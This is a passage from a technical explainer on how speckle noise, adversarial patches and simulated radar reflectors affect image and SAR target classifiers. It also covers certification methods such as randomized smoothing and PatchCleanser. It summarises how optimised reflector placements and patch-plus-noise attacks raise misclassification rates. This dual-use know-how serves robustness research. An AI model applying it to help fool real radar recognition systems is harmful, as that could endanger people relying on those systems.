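The noise model also has to be right. Suppose a classifier fails whenever one important pixel drops below a tenth of its true intensity. With four-look speckle, this happens in 0.08% of draws, so the classifier has a 46% chance of passing all 1,000 draws. With single-look speckle, it would fail in 9.5% of draws. Unrealistic grain can cause the same kind of mistake, since many important pixels may go dark together.

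The bound also doesn't cover an attacker, who can search for the rare failures. Guaranteeing that no failures exist is much harder. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that for some problems, if even a tiny share of input changes is allowed to cause errors, a classifier can learn from no more data than ordinary training needs, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Can randomized smoothing cover speckle?

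Randomized smoothing uses random noise to get a guarantee against chosen changes. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common label. In the usual version, described in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), the noise is additive and Gaussian. If the winning label has probability $p$ above one half, no additive change shorter than

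$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the output. Length here means the square root of the summed squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the limit is 1.16. In practice $p$ comes from a sample, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) stresses that the guarantee has to allow for sampling error. If 990 of 1,000 copies get the label, the limit falls to about 1.06. The speckle in the first section's toy example made a change about 33.6 long, far outside this limit.

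In *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, Muravev and Petiushko (2021) extended randomized smoothing to multiplicative factors. They draw the factors from a Rayleigh distribution, which also describes single-look speckle in amplitude images. One of their theorems allows many independent factors, so in principle each pixel could have its own.

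Their experiments on multiplicative changes, however, use gamma correction, which raises every pixel to the same power. No published test appears to use a separate factor for each pixel. Clipping and rounding would be a problem, because the proof requires two successive changes to combine exactly into one. Even for gamma correction, accounting for rounding to 8 bits reduced the certified accuracy considerably.

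The guarantee would also be narrow. If we take logarithms, the factors add and the Gaussian formula applies. With the same $\sigma$ and $p$ as before, it would allow one pixel to change by a factor of 3.2, but if all 50,176 pixels changed equally, each could change by only about 0.5%. The limit is strict because it covers the most harmful combination of factors. Natural speckle makes much larger changes, but at random, so counting mistakes over many random draws of speckle gives a more useful guarantee.

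## What happens when patches and noise meet in one image?

When a camera photographs an adversarial patch at dusk, sensor noise affects both the patch and everything around it. Most tests of patches or noise include only one of the two. *The Unseen Adversaries*, which Kumar and Agarwal presented at the machine-learning conference AISTATS in May 2026, combines both in the same images.

### Ten classifiers under patches and noise

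The experiment used 5,000 ImageNet pictures and the ten patches from ImageNet-Patch, which Pintor and colleagues had optimised on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. It then added Gaussian noise, shot noise or impulse noise (isolated extreme pixels), all at severity 2. The table shows the accuracy of five of the ten classifiers.

| Network | Clean | Patch | Patch and Gaussian | Patch and shot | Patch and impulse |
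|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 6.9% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 19.7% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 85.1% | 82.7% | 68.2% | 64.9% | 62.8% |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 85.7% | 83.7% | 67.0% | 64.2% | 66.1% |

Kumar and Agarwal conclude that noise amplifies the patches. The accuracies can't establish this, because the study doesn't report accuracy with noise alone and uses noisy images without patches only to test patch detectors. If shot noise made ResNet-18 misclassify 90% of the images it would otherwise get right, whether or not they had a patch, its accuracy on images with both would be the same 2.9%.

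The attack success rates are better evidence. Each of the ten patches has a different target class, and noise alone can give an image only one label, which can match at most one of the ten targets. If the two errors merely added up, noise could therefore raise the average success rate by at most 10 percentage points. On six of the ten networks, it raised the rate by 18 to 32 points, so noise made the patches more effective on these networks. With shot noise, for example, the rate on ResNet-18 rose from 46.1% to 77.5%. On ViT-B/16, the rate rose only from 0.7% to 5.0%, which noise alone could explain.

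A likely reason is that noise weakens the evidence for the true class across the image, while the patch's strong contrasts survive. Two errors can also do far more damage together than apart simply because a label changes at a threshold. For example, the linear classifier from the first section, with weights of +1 or −1 on 50,176 pixels of brightness 0.5, might give an image a score of 156. Speckle with $\sigma = 0.6$ moves the score with a standard deviation of about 67, which flips the label in 1% of draws if we ignore clipping. A 16 by 16 patch can lower the score by 128, to 28, so it never flips the label on its own. With the patch in place and speckle on the rest of the image, the label flips in 34% of draws.

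Kumar and Agarwal didn't test speckle. Of their three noise types, shot noise is the closest because it is also stronger in bright areas, but its standard deviation grows with the square root of the brightness, while speckle's grows in proportion to the brightness. The transformers' good results also come from patches that Pintor and colleagues had optimised on CNNs.

The same patches alone had little effect on object detectors. On the COCO collection of everyday scenes, they lowered YOLOv8's mAP from 36.7% to 33.4%, and adding noise lowered it to 15.9%. Faster R-CNN fell from 36.9% to 33.6% with patches and to 20.9% with both. Much of the combined loss may come from the noise itself, but again there is no noise-only figure to check this.

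### Finding the patch in a noisy picture

Kumar and Agarwal also built patch detectors. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and a simple classifier sorts the lists into clean and patched. They trained each detector on clean images and images with one of the ten patches, all without noise. These are the results for a linear classifier, using features from VGG16 for familiar patches and from a vision transformer for unfamiliar ones:

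| Test images | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar patch | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Familiar patch, with noise | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| Unfamiliar patches | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Unfamiliar patches, with noise | 74% | 71% |

An unfamiliar patch was a much bigger problem for the detectors than noise. But even the unfamiliar patches came from the same set of ten, which were all made the same way, and none was designed to evade detection. Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, so we can't tell whether noise caused missed patches or false alarms.

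Adding random noise to the training images didn't help. The best detector trained this way scored 85.3% on unfamiliar patches and 79.8% when the images were also noisy, about the same as without the added noise.

### Do errors under noise predict errors under attack?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that random noise and faint adversarial changes expose the same weakness. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose correct and incorrect answers lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes an error with probability $\mu$, the nearest error to the clean image is at distance

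$$d = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the noise itself typically has a length of $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.54. A classifier that fails on 1% of random changes of that length must therefore also fail on a well-chosen change less than a twentieth as long.

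Deep networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues measured how closely such networks follow the linear formula. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the linear prediction, both for networks with ordinary training and for those trained on noise. An adversarially trained network deviated more, with errors somewhat further away than predicted.

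They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that needs no such measurements. For any classifier with an error rate $\mu$ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Because this bound applies only to distances from the noisy copies, the claim about the clean image rests on the experiments. In one exception, a network trained adversarially on handwritten digits resisted small changes better but did no better under noise.

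The argument doesn't carry over directly to patches, because it gives the length of a harmful change but not which pixels the change uses. For a linear classifier, a patch over region $P$ can flip the label if

$$\sum_{i \in P} |w_i|\, r_i > f(x)$$

where $w_i$ is a pixel's weight, $r_i$ is how far the pixel can move in the harmful direction and $f(x)$ is the clean score. The error rate under noise depends on the sum of the squared weights over the whole image, which could be spread out or concentrated in one place.

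Two classifiers can do equally well under noise but very differently under a patch attack. For example, suppose a second classifier has weights of +7 or −7 on a single square of 1,024 pixels and zero on the rest. Its squared weights add up to 50,176, the same total as for the classifier that scored 156. If the second classifier also scores 156, both fail on 1% of draws of Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, and both have their nearest error at a distance of 0.70. But a 16 by 16 patch lowers the first classifier's score by at most 128 and the second's by up to 896, so it can flip only the second classifier's label.

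Ford and colleagues recommend testing defences under noise. Several defences that other researchers had already broken also failed to improve accuracy under Gaussian noise, so this simple test would have exposed them. Training on noise gave some protection against faint attacks in their experiments and in those of Rusak and colleagues, but neither team tested patches.

The paper also reports a case in which two errors compounded without an attacker. An Inception v3 network trained on noise classified 57% of images correctly under the benchmark's harshest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 10% on the benchmark's published copies, which have the same kind of noise but are compressed as JPEG files, a difference people can hardly see.

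### Masking certificates on speckled images

PatchCleanser's proof assumes that an attack leaves every pixel outside the patch unchanged. Speckle doesn't break this assumption within a single exposure. If a patch is in the scene and the imaging system then multiplies everything by speckle $s$, the result is

$$\big((1-m) * x + m * p\big) * s = (1-m) * (x * s) + m * (p * s)$$

The right-hand side is the speckled image $x * s$ with a patch whose pixels are $p * s$. A certificate for $x * s$ covers any patch content, including $p * s$.

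The next exposure has new speckle, so its pixels also differ from the first exposure's outside the patch. The first certificate does not cover it, and the classifier has to get all 666 masked predictions right again. Suppose each prediction has a 0.1% chance of being wrong under fresh speckle. If the errors always occur together, 0.1% of exposures lose their certificate. If they are independent, 49% do, and if they never coincide, 67% do. High accuracy on individual masked images is therefore not enough to predict certified accuracy under speckle.

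A tester can measure the share of exposures that would get a certificate by running all 666 predictions on each of many speckled copies of an image. If 1,000 copies all pass, the share is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, provided the speckle model is right. For each of those exposures, the guarantee covers every patch of the permitted size. Kumar and Agarwal list PatchCleanser among earlier defences but don't test it on their noisy images. Training a classifier on images with both masks and speckle would probably raise the share that pass.

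Radar software often divides an image by its brightest pixel. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* that one very strong reflector can then suppress the whole target. A reflector four times as bright as the next brightest pixel would reduce every other pixel to a quarter of its usual value. Masking the reflector afterwards doesn't undo this, so the software would have to rescale each image using only the unmasked pixels.

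### Do filters weaken patches?

Peng and colleagues tested several attacks on 1,000 MSTAR radar images that all eight of their networks had classified correctly. One attack digitally pasted in a LaVAN patch covering about 2% of the image. They then added mild noise or applied a filter, with windows of 7 by 7 pixels for most networks. The table shows the average error rate across the eight networks.

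| Attack | Unaltered | Added noise | Gaussian filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN patch | 38.9% | 37.7% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Three simulated reflectors | 87.2% | 86.8% | 70.4% | 62.7% |
| Speckle-variant attack | 85.6% | 85.1% | 83.4% | 77.0% |

Both filters almost eliminated the patch's effect, but this probably has more to do with LaVAN than with patches in general. Karmon and colleagues had found that a LaVAN patch made for one position could fail after moving by a single pixel, and here shrinking the image and enlarging it again also cut the error rate, to 3.0%. An attacker who optimises a coarse, smooth pattern to work in blurred photographs is also preparing it for this kind of filtering. The attacks in the table also did not account for the filters. A Gaussian filter is a weighted average, so an attacker can include it in the optimisation and compute gradients through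 it. On photographs, the filter in Filtered-ViT added little protection against a larger patch.

The noise was additive, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Single-look speckle in an amplitude image has a standard deviation of 0.26 at brightness 0.5, so we can infer little about speckle from the patch's survival under the added noise.

Peng and colleagues didn't try a despeckling filter. Ordinary smoothing is a poor substitute because good despeckling filters are designed to preserve strong detail. In a black and white chequerboard patch, for example, the pixels vary as much relative to their mean as at the edge in the earlier Lee filter example. The Lee filter would keep three quarters of the patch's contrast at four looks, but at one look it would turn the whole pattern grey.

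Despeckling may be more effective against attacks that add small bright points. According to *Hiding Local Manipulations on SAR Images* (2024), a study of forged radar images, despeckling can remove real point reflectors from an image. It could therefore erase an attacker's reflectors, but also the real ones that identify a vehicle.

### What an attacker can change in a radar image

A printed patch works on a camera because ink changes how much red, green and blue light the paper reflects. The MSTAR radar used waves about 3 cm long, thousands of times the thickness of a layer of ink, so ordinary ink hardly affects them. The radar therefore records nearly the same echo from a printed sheet as from a blank one. The echo depends mainly on an object's shape, its roughness on the scale of the wavelength and how well its material conducts electricity.

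Many published attacks avoid the problem by editing the finished image. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) found that five networks were highly vulnerable to changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. Adversarial training kept accuracy at roughly 70 to 90% on MSTAR, but it gave almost no protection at 3/255. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) warps the image instead of adding a pattern to it. Such attacks can reveal weaknesses, but *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) points out that the attacker would have to break into the radar system to alter the pixels.

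A more realistic attacker puts radar reflectors near the target. Peng and colleagues simulate these with a standard model of radar echoes, which describes each reflector by its strength, position, length and orientation. They add the simulated reflectors to the original image and search for the values that most increase the classifier's loss. Their attack caused errors on 53.7% of images with one reflector, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three.

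Peng and colleagues simplify the radar physics by adding magnitudes, whereas real echoes can also cancel. If the reflector's amplitude is ten times that of the existing signal, the total varies only between 9 and 11 times that signal, so the simplification matters mainly for weak reflectors and bright parts of the target. The attack can also place reflectors in the target's radar shadow. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) object in *SAIPAS* that this may be physically impossible, because the radar's waves don't reach the shadow.

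Lemeire and colleagues use corner reflectors made of three metal plates. Each simulated reflector measures 30 cm and appears bright from a quarter of all compass directions, so four can cover every direction. The attacker doesn't know where the radar will fly, so they optimise the reflectors' positions and angles for their average effect over many viewing directions, much as Brown and colleagues optimised a patch over random positions and sizes.

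When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, four optimised reflectors caused errors on 69.1% of the images it had previously got right. Four randomly placed reflectors caused errors on only 7.4%, so the result isn't just due to extra bright spots. With eight optimised reflectors, the error rate rose to 82.2%. The test included images the classifier had trained on, and everything was simulated. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has yet physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar system.

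Speckle is a problem for the attacker too, because a change that depends on the exact grain of one image may fail on the next. Lemeire and colleagues describe attacks that suppress speckle during the search, for example by randomly masking pixels, to focus the search on more stable features. The speckle-variant attack in the table above manipulates the speckle pattern instead. When Peng and colleagues tried it on networks it hadn't been optimised for, it caused errors on 38.3% of images on average, against 18.4% for the LaVAN patch and about 1% for faint gradient attacks. It also smooths its changes over 15 by 15 pixels, which may explain much of this advantage and much of why it survives filtering. The attack is digital, so an attacker can't simply reproduce its changes with metal objects.

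### Does protection against one error carry over?

*Bayes-SAR Net*, by Dera, Rasool and colleagues, offers some evidence that one design can help with both noise and attacks. They replaced a CNN's fixed weights with probability distributions and classified land cover in radar images. This raised accuracy from 69.9% to 77.8% at the highest level of added Gaussian noise, and from 47.4% to 56.1% at the highest level of a digital attack. They never applied the noise and the attack to the same copy of the image.

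Adversarial training was much more specific. Peng and colleagues trained AConvNet, a small CNN designed for radar, either on simulated reflectors or on faint changes to the whole image, and tested each version against both attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under three reflectors | Under faint changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 8.1% | 41.9% |
| With reflectors | 97.4% | 46.3% | 13.4% |
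| With faint changes | 96.5% | 10.9% | 86.5% |

Training on faint changes gave almost no protection against reflectors, and training on reflectors made the network much more vulnerable to faint changes. This happened even though both were deliberate attacks on the same network and radar images, so there is little reason to expect a defence against patches to work against speckle unless someone has tested it.
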